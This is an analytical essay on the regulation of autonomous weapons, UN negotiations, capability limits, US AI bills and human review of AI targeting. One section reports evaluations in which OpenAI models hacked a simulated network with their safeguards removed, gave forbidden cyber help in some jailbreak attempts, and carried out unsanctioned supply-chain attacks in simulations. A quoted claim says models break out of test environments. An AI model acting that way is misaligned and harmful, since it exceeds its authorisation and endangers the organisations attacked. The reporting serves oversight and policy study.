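The lack of figures is partly deliberate, since a reasonable time limit for a ship's gun would make no sense for a drone over a city. But without figures, two states could both accept measure B while one let its munitions search for ten minutes and the other for ten hours.

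UNODA dates the next draft of the GGE's report to 7 July 2026. According to the ICRC, the draft kept the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit (paragraph 32) and the requirement for human judgement and control (paragraph 36). Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, lists the draft's main components, including limits on scale, target type, time, space and the number of engagements. The draft also allowed only a human to change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and required that people be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

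The July draft no longer restricted LAWS to military objects, which made it weaker than the December draft in that respect. But paragraph 39 added a requirement that the way a LAWS operates be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This means people should be able to foresee what the weapon will do, count on it to do that consistently, and afterwards reconstruct what happened and understand why.

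These four properties matter more as weapons become more capable. A commander can confine a weapon to a perimeter but still not know what it will do there unless it is predictable. The ICRC therefore reads paragraph 39 together with the ban in paragraph 32. A strict requirement for explainability could rule out much current image-recognition software, because engineers often cannot say why a neural network classified an object as it did. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation at the group's next session proposed a looser standard, under which systems would have to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement.

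### The final week before adoption

The last session of the GGE's three-year mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September. On 3 September, the Chair circulated a revised draft and explained his main changes. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript made by speech recognition, records his explanation. The table follows each limit through the drafts and that week's debate.

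| Limit | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Week of 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, time, area and number of engagements | States should restrict them | Kept | No deletion among the Chair's announced changes |
| Target type | Limits on types, and military objects only | Limits on types; "military objects only" removed | ICRC asked for a restriction to objects military by nature; the Chair announced no such addition |
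| Self-modification | No significant change to the mission without a human | Only a human can change targets and mission parameters | A clause on mission parameters was still there on 4 September |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction or similar | Ability to deactivate or neutralise | No deletion among the Chair's announced changes |
| Predictability and reliability | No express requirement | Required | Still in the draft of 3 September |
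| Traceability and explainability | No express requirement | Both required | Traceability still there on 3 September; explainability weakened |
| Human review of targets | A human assesses the legal obligations; no check of each target | A human in the chain of command can assess compliance | Chain of command still there on 3 September |
| Making or acquiring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Kept, as paragraph 34 | Deleted on 3 September |

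Delegations kept changing the text until Friday evening, so a limit in Thursday's draft may not have reached the adopted report in the same form.

The clearest loss was the old paragraph 34, under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS they could not use lawfully. The Chair told delegations that some of them could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He thought "should" might weaken obligations states already had, so he removed the paragraph and left the question to future negotiations.

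That morning, Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's deletion. The Philippines, New Zealand, Cuba and Chile also raised it in the afternoon, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Cuba pointed out that most delegations in the room had supported the paragraph. The paragraph was the closest thing in the drafts to a capability limit. Without it, the main check on building an unlawful weapon would be each state's own legal review.

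Some of the smaller edits also changed what the text would require. Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as predictability, reliability and traceability. The Chair changed a requirement that people understand a weapon into one that the weapon *can be* understood, because he thought actual understanding would be hard to guarantee. Under the new wording, a commander who had not learned how the weapon works might still meet the requirement if clear instructions were available.

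The phrase "human judgement and control" also seems to have changed. On 1 September Human Rights Watch urged delegations to apply the word "human" to both judgement and control. By that Friday, Türkiye's delegate was saying "control and human judgment", and the Chair used the same order when he presented the adopted report the following week. If the report has that wording, a state could argue that some of the control may come from software.

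Türkiye's statement shows how little a state might have to change to accept the report. In the United Nations transcript from 4 September, its delegate agreed to join the consensus on several conditions. Türkiye takes "must" in the text to refer only to obligations states already have. It sees no new legal standard in the references to human judgement and no requirement for constant human control. It also believes that a weapon may act on its own within mission parameters that a human has authorised, and that nobody should have to share source code or training data.

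The GGE adopted the report by consensus that evening. The Chair called it "a monumental result" when he presented it, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report left out some of the group's progress, but judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

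It was an achievement to get 128 states, each with a veto, to agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems and a list of safeguards. But Türkiye could accept the text even though it opposes a binding treaty, which suggests that the text alone would not force many changes to weapons.

### Deciding what counts as an autonomous weapon

Any treaty would need to define the weapons it covers. The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapons system by what it is "capable of". According to the United Nations transcript from 4 September, the Chair recorded the group's understanding that these words refer to what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. The Group of Governmental Experts had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them.

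The Pentagon's flowchart lets a weapon skip senior review if its makers intend it only for semi-autonomous use. Under a capability test, that intention would not be enough to exempt it. Such a test suits supporters of a treaty, who worry that a military could switch off the weapon's approval step in a crisis.

The Chair also explained the report's phrase "specific group of targets". If the people planning an attack have identified one particular enemy formation, choosing targets within it does not seem to make the weapon a LAWS. The weapon can count as one if they have given it only a category, such as tanks of one model, and it selects which ones to attack. The United States draws nearly the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

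These two rules can conflict for a drone like Helsing's HX-2. Its operator confirms one particular tank, but the drone may be able to attack without that confirmation.

Networks are even harder to classify. Earlier drafts described a LAWS as weapons with "functionally integrated" components that "can identify, select, and engage a target", as quoted in Aurel Sari's post for EJIL: Talk! (2026). Sari reads "functionally integrated" to mean that a component counts as part of the weapon only if the weapon needs it to work. He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not part of the weapon.

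The adopted report has a looser phrase, "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The Chair told delegations that this means the same as the old phrase, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire. The network can assign these jobs differently each time, so the combination that makes up the weapon is not fixed and may be impossible to know in advance.

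A network with 20 sensors, 3 analysis programs and 10 launchers could combine one of each in 600 ways. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful. Sari warns that equipment that is not a weapon might need such a review merely because it could feed into an attack. It is unclear whether the states in the GGE intended this.

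Networks also make it harder to say where a limit applies. Capping one launcher at two engagements does little if the network can pass the next target to another launcher. The limit would have to apply to the whole network, and someone would have to count engagements across it.

Sari does not consider the wide definition a flaw in itself. It closes an obvious loophole, but it could also make strict rules harder to agree on. Governments may accept a ban that affects a few unusual munitions but resist the same ban if it might cover their radars and command software.

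### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. JURIST reported that during the conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a binding protocol.

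Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the wording through the week, although much of the bargaining was private. Early on, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, opponents had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the proposal's operative parts. Someone had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

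The majority then gave way in stages. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer included a commitment to make the instrument binding. Løvold writes that Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

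The deletion of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than the change of verb, which attracted the most attention. Diplomats who elaborate a text can still end up with a treaty. But without that phrase, which described the two-tier approach, opponents can argue that the new instrument does not have to prohibit anything.

The GGE will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A single state can still block a binding protocol. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. JURIST reported that the ICRC regretted the conference's failure to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

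In the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and where no state has a veto, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that support a treaty, so many governments evidently want international work on the subject but have not committed themselves to one.

### The case against new law, and the replies

A week after the GGE adopted its report, Russia's delegate argued that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript). He added that LAWS have large advantages and could reduce the harm of war. Russia considers human control important for obeying the law, but it wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also thinks talks outside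 the CCW would be counterproductive.

The United States also starts from existing law, and it repeats its arguments that the standard of human judgement should be flexible and that capable weapons are precise.

Supporters of a treaty accept that existing law applies. But most governments at the conference said it was not designed for automated targeting decisions. For example, commanders must take feasible precautions, but the law does not define how long a weapon may search unsupervised before launching it counts as careless. Austria fears "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", under which every state claims to follow the same law while permitting very different weapons.

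Russia and the United States have a fair point about flexibility, since a rule written in 2028 may not suit the weapons of 2038. Most of the limits in the drafts allow for this by specifying what commanders must restrict but not by how much. The objection is stronger against the ICRC's two additions, which would apply everywhere, including places where an autonomous weapon would endanger no civilians.

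The two-tier approach is compatible with much of the claim that capable weapons reduce harm. Engineers could still improve guidance and target recognition, and forces could still use autonomous weapons against tanks and missiles. Under the ICRC's version, an operator would have to select any target that is a person or an object that is only temporarily military. The legal status of these targets can also change fastest, so an error-free test record would be less informative about them than about tanks.

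Russia's proposal to let each state choose its own form of control is harder to reconcile with the purpose of a common limit. If each state defines human control for itself, its opponents and the civilians it endangers cannot know what it has promised. A treaty would at least set one commitment that everyone could cite.

The practical difficulty is getting the most important states to make that promise. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. States did this for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, but Russia, the United States and China have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ICRC's prohibitions in full, because no opponent could veto them, but it would not bind those three states unless they joined.

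## The view that capability itself must be restricted

A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave drones as capable as before, even if every state joined and complied. Some people think this capability is the real danger, and that governments should restrict what anyone may build, train or possess. They argue that someone can lift a limit on use faster than others can respond, that a capable system can do great harm within the limit, and that nobody knows its abilities well enough to set the limit in the right place.

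### How quickly a limit can disappear

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) treats autonomy in a weapon as essentially a matter of software, perhaps little more than a checkbox on a screen. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical from the outside. Even if a state let inspectors read its code, it could change the code back within minutes of the inspection.

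The main benefit of a capability limit is the extra time it gives one side to respond when the other breaks an agreement. Suppose two hostile countries each own 5,000 strike drones that wait for an operator's confirmation before attacking. During a crisis, one of them removes that step with an overnight software update, and the other has until morning to respond. If neither country had target-recognition software, the one that broke the agreement would first have to develop, test and install it, which might take months or years, and the other country might notice.

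Altmann and Sauer think time matters because humans have used it to prevent wars. During the Cold War, sunlight reflecting off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident both produced false warnings of nuclear attack. People had time to check the warnings because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Two swarms of drones at close range would have to react in a split second, so software that mistook sunlight for a rocket flame might start a battle before anyone had checked.

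A capability can also cause fear while a limit on autonomy keeps it from being used. Altmann and Sauer write that if swarms could attack nuclear forces, nuclear-armed rivals would trust each other less, even if an attacker had little confidence of success. A promise to keep a human in the loop would only partly reassure a rival who could not see how the system was configured.

But a limit on software may not give governments much time either. Altmann and Sauer point out that software is easy to copy and steal, and that in 2017 engineers could already make a remotely controlled combat drone fire in response to a simple pattern. They thought any country developing armed drones could obtain a crude autonomous weapon. The number of countries with armed drones had risen from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. Nuclear weapons need ores and centrifuges, which governments can track. To get similar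 warning of autonomous weapons, governments would probably have to restrict the drones themselves.

### A model tested without its safeguards

AI companies also depend on limits that someone could remove. OpenAI trains its models to refuse certain requests for help with hacking, monitors how people use them and gives less help to accounts it considers risky. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of three OpenAI models with the safeguards against hacking switched off.

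AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had considered likely threats and reviewed its security, and had not deliberately planted a way in. Each model had to find and exploit a route by itself.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

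The task was easier than a real attack on a well-protected company. The institute acknowledged that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. It also warned that the results do not reflect how the public versions of the models, which have safeguards on, perform.

The test therefore measured capability alone. The contrast with Sol shows what a capability limit might achieve. If OpenAI had stopped at Sol, a thief or a careless employee who removed the safeguards would have had a model that failed this test, so the safeguards matter far more for GPT-6.2 Astra than for Sol.

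Those safeguards have improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's monitoring may catch people who keep trying. But the danger also depends on what the model can do when it complies, so Astra could be more dangerous than Sol even though it refuses more often.

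### Harm in ways the limit permits

A limit can also work as intended and still allow serious harm. Altmann and Sauer note that very small drones could carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that this would be enough to assassinate a political leader or damage sensitive military equipment. A commander might restrict a swarm to military radars inside a fixed perimeter, with one strike per drone. This would satisfy the limits on target type, area and number of engagements in the CCW drafts. But if one of the radars is used to detect incoming nuclear missiles, its owner may conclude that a nuclear attack has begun.

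With general-purpose AI, the same permission can become more dangerous as the system improves. Suppose a model can only answer questions, and a person reads each answer before doing anything with it. A weak model might repeat standard security advice, but a much stronger one might explain a flaw in widely used software that nobody else has found. Any reader could then exploit the flaw, even though the model never acted on its own.

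Companies usually give their models much broader permissions than this. A coding agent, for example, writes software that other organisations may install. In simulations by AISI, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

A developer could respond by limiting how much information the system can output. One hundred yes-or-no answers contain at most 100 bits, about as much as a dozen characters of text. Even a very capable model could not fit much attack software into that. But the limit would make the model much less useful, and a single "yes" could still do great harm if it authorised a missile launch. So limiting output can contain a very capable system only if nobody uses its answers for decisions that could cause a disaster.

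### Drawing limits without knowing what a system can do

Setting a sensible operating envelope requires predicting what the system might do inside it. Altmann and Sauer consider such prediction impossible for fully autonomous rival swarms, because neither side can test its software against the other's in advance and nobody can work out every way the two might interact.

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set prices automatically. Each program worked as its owner intended, but they reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. If two armies' automated systems reacted to each other in a similar way, the conflict could escalate before anyone intervened, because people might not have as much time to act.

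The abilities of general-purpose models have also surprised the people who measure them. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded even that projection. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth by a factor of about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Officials who used the November estimate to set limits for 2026 would have planned for less than half the growth implied by the February estimate.

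An assessment of a model can become outdated when a newer version of the same model appears. An earlier AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that might take a human expert 20 hours. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also solved a second network that no earlier model had solved. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected Zero Energy, a much harder test, to last "for a lot longer".

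However, this uncertainty also weakens some capability limits. A regulator who blocks only models with dangerous abilities must first detect those abilities with the same imperfect tests. Limits on inputs, such as the computing power used in training, avoid this problem because officials can measure inputs without knowing what the model will be able to do. Uncertainty about capability is therefore a better argument for simple limits with a wide safety margin than for capability limits in general.

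### Bills before the US Congress

Members of Congress proposed several restrictions on advanced AI in the second half of 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI. Two other bills are at opposite extremes on restricting capability. The AI Kill Switch Act would not restrict it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The term usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

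| Bill | Main restriction | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | None |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations evaluate models; the government can block dangerous ones | Depends on whether the government intervenes |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Developers can still build the model |
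| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test models before internal or external use; officials can limit how fast capabilities grow | Can slow or stop growth |
| Sanders bill | Nobody may build superintelligence | Permanent ban above a certain level |

Requiring approval before release is only partly a capability limit. It would keep a dangerous model away from the public, so fewer people could misuse it or remove its safeguards. But the developer would still have the model, and someone might steal it.

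The SAFE AI Act goes further because it covers a company's internal use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development. For example, CAISI might allow the length of tasks that models can complete to double only once a year. A company whose models' task length was doubling every 4.7 months would reach that limit after one doubling and then have to wait for the rest of the year. Hashim and colleagues think this part of the bill would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

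The sponsors' reasons have more to do with distrust of companies than with capability itself. Jacobs objects in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Senator Adam Schiff made a similar argument before introducing MONITOR. His *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) recalls that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and calls the result a failure. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), campaign groups asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent evaluations before companies deploy models, even internally.

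These are good reasons for binding law, but such a law could just require better safeguards. The bounds on growth and the ban on superintelligence depend more directly on the claim that some capabilities are too dangerous to have at all.

The bills would also be difficult to put into practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a similar proposal and warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about fourteenfold over those 18 months.

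Congress would also have to decide how dangerous a model must be to justify blocking it. Anthropic's draft bill would block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Numerical thresholds make the rule clearer, but officials would still have to predict how much harm a model would cause.

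### What earlier arms treaties banned

Altmann and Sauer propose a ban on deploying and using autonomous weapons, and say in a note that there are valid arguments for extending it to development and testing. They think it would be futile and "severely misguided" to prohibit the underlying AI or robotics, which have many civilian uses. Their proposal is therefore mainly a limit on use, even though they give the clearest account of how easily such a limit can disappear.

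Their model is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits states from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even though some of these lasers could injure eyes. The protocol also exempts blinding that is a side effect of a laser's legitimate military use. It therefore bans weapons based on their designed purpose and leaves the underlying capability in place.

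A ban on models "specifically designed" for hacking would not work well for general-purpose AI. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into networks, but the ban would probably not cover it, because the skills this takes, such as reading code and planning a long task, are also useful for ordinary programming. The ban might cover a smaller model that someone had trained only to attack networks, even if that model was much less dangerous.

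The treaties on biological and chemical weapons go further and cover development and possession as well as use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity suited to that purpose. A water company may keep tonnes of chlorine for disinfection, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army puts it into shells.

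The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about chemicals that have few peaceful uses. Each state may hold at most one tonne in total of the most tightly controlled chemicals, such as sarin, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. This cap is closer to a pure capability limit because it applies even if the state's intentions are good.

Governments could copy parts of this approach for AI. They could put strict limits on specialised models with few peaceful uses and judge other models by their purpose. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the same copy might help one user repair a flaw and another exploit it. To tell these uses apart, the developer would have to look at each request, which brings back limits on use.

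Limits on quantity are also hard to apply to AI models. One tonne of sarin is less dangerous than a hundred, but anyone who has one copy of a model can easily make a hundred. The nearest equivalent to a quantity of sarin is probably the computing power needed to train or run a model. The three treaties show that governments can agree to give up dangerous weapons while keeping useful materials, but none of them limits a general technology on the grounds that it might become too capable.

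### Dual use, rivals and defence

Critics object that capability limits would sacrifice too many benefits. Altmann and Sauer give the example of lidar, a laser sensor that lets self-driving cars see their surroundings. Its price fell from five figures to a few hundred dollars as the car industry adopted it. The same sensor can guide a military robot, but a ban would hurt carmakers more than armies. Limits on general-purpose models could sacrifice even more, because they might delay progress in medicine and science as well as in hacking.

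Giving up the benefits of a capability may be easier to accept when the restriction covers only weapons. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits. That argument is harder to apply to a technology whose benefits are mostly civilian.

Rivals who refuse to join are a problem for any limit, but a bigger one for capability limits. Altmann and Sauer oppose an international moratorium on developing autonomous weapons partly because it would be easy to break. They also quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions except where events move faster than humans can react. Work conceded that a less scrupulous competitor might force the country to reconsider.

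A country that has limited only how it uses its drones could respond to such a competitor quickly, while one that had never developed the software would be far behind. Because an autonomy limit is easy to remove, it is weak in a crisis, but governments are also more willing to accept it.

Advanced AI may be easier to control than drone software, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. But controls on chips can fail too. Hashim and colleagues describe hearings in December 2026 at which members of Congress questioned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia about chips that had allegedly reached China through another company.

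Capability limits could also deprive people of useful defences. A model that can find a way into a network can help the network's owner close it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. If a law kept such models from everyone, those organisations would have to do so without them, while attackers might get a similar model from a developer outside the law's reach. Altmann faced the same problem with weapons. In their notes, Altmann and Sauer mention his earlier proposal with Mark Gubrud, which discusses possible exceptions for existing systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

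Regulators might solve part of the problem by giving defenders a new model before the public can use it. But they would then have to trust every approved company to stop its staff from copying the model or using it to attack someone else's network.

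## Does human approval bound the harm when AI does the analysis?

Governments that want to keep a highly capable system often promise that a person will approve what it does. The promise is only worth something if that person notices when the software is wrong. Suppose a program proposes *n* targets, a share *e* of them are mistakes, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the mistakes. Then:

**Wrong targets approved = n × e × (1 − d)**

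If the program proposes 1,000 targets and 10% are wrong, reviewers who catch no mistakes approve 100 wrong targets, while reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes approve 10. Approval can therefore greatly reduce harm, but unlike a cap on engagements, it does not set a ceiling, because the number of proposals can grow. If the program proposes 10,000 targets with the same error rate, reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes still approve 100 wrong ones.

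### Software that chooses but does not fire

A program might rank every building in a city by how likely it is to be an enemy command post. An officer then looks at the top entry, agrees with it and passes it to a pilot, who bombs the building. The program's ranking determines which building the pilot bombs unless the officer or the pilot finds a reason to stop.

This program is a decision-support system, which most autonomy limits do not cover. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS covered only weapons that act "without intervention by a human operator". The officer's approval is an intervention even if it takes two seconds, so a military can stay outside the rules by keeping the approval step but making it very quick.

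The limits on area, duration and number of engagements don't cover the program either, because they apply to weapons and the program only produces a list. The GGE's capability test from September 2026 also doesn't cover it, because a ranking program cannot attack anything by itself. *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI.

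Negotiators did consider the quality of human review. The December draft recommended that, "as much as possible", states prevent and mitigate *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A later provision would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises Washington Post reporting, American and Russian diplomats had this provision removed in September. They spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave.

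The final report also omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as Human Rights Watch noted. A reviewer who can't find out why a program chose a building as a target can check little except whether the choice looks plausible. The report still affirms that obeying the law requires human control and judgement, but each state can decide whether that includes looking at each target.

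### The clause on "nominal human input"

Two years earlier, in July 2024, the Chair of the GGE had proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that addressed token approval. It covered weapons that can select and engage a target without further human intervention after activation, as well as those that need "only nominal human input after activation" and therefore operate without appropriate human involvement and judgement.

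In its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, welcomed the clause as a way to prevent bad-faith interpretations and loopholes. The organisation added that states must not permit any weapon, or any practice in the use of force, that lacks meaningful human control.

The clause on "nominal human input" was deleted during the August session. According to Stop Killer Robots, delegates spent nearly three days on the definition, and in the final hours the Chair presented a version he had produced after private consultations with a few states. Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, reports that Panama objected to the deletion because most of those in the room had supported the clause. The November 2024 definition, quoted in Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*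 (2025), has no such clause, and neither does the December 2025 draft.

The clause would have mattered most for weapons like the HX-2 drone. If an operator confirmed every target within a second of seeing it, critics could have used the clause to argue that the drone was autonomous in practice. The clause would probably not have covered the program that ranks buildings, because the July text excluded autonomous systems that are not weapons. Campaigners were already worried about such programs. At the same session, Stop Killer Robots (2024) said it was horrified by reports that Israel was using AI-powered decision-support systems in Gaza.

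The word "nominal" would also have been hard to apply. Ten seconds may be enough to recognise an incoming rocket on a radar screen but far too little to establish that a man belongs to an armed group. A workable rule would have to specify what the reviewer must check, as well as for how long.

### Two failures in air defence

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

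Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's inquiry. He found that Aegis, the ship's computerised combat system, had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty thought stress had played a large part, and that crew members had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

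The *Vincennes* accident is evidence that a human decision can go badly wrong even when the machine's data are right, especially when people are frightened and have to find the important number on a crowded display. People sometimes cite the accident as an example of automation bias, but Fogarty found nearly the opposite. The crew might have spared the airliner if they had believed the computer's altitude readings.

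The Patriot accidents of 2003 fit the usual account of automation bias better. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that the operators' training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system. If the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

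On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. The board described the system's way of operating as largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, and it recommended more oversight and control by operators.

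The board also pointed out that there had been roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, even very accurate software can give misleading alarms. Suppose it recognises every real missile and mislabels only 1 friendly flight in 4,000. It will then raise about one false alarm for each real missile, so an operator who trusts every alarm will be wrong about half of them. The operator needs a second source of information, such as a call to air traffic controllers, more than another look at the same screen.

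### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* reported on software that the Israeli army used to find people to attack in Gaza. The investigation, published with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war.

The officers described a program that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their patterns of communication. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army chose a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target. At its peak the program marked about 37,000 people.

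About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these targets by hand. They judged 90% of the sample correct, and the army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he had "zero added value as a human". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was a man.

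Checking only the target's sex catches very few kinds of mistake. An officer listening to the voice would notice if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but if he had given it to his son or brother, the officer would hear a man and approve the strike. B. described this second mistake as common.

The 90% figure may also have been too optimistic for much of the war. It applied to the targets that staff had sampled, and a sample taken at a high threshold is weak evidence of the error rate at a lower one. B. said that officers attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a militant brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

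Approval also depended on an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. For every 100 junior targets, the lower figure would permit up to 1,500 civilian deaths. At a 10% error rate, about 10 of those targets would be wrongly marked as militants. Even perfect review of the targets' identities would therefore have left most of the permitted harm in place, because it came from an allowance set by people, not by the software.

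The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny the central claims. In a response to the Guardian, they called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. They said that they do not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm of every strike individually.

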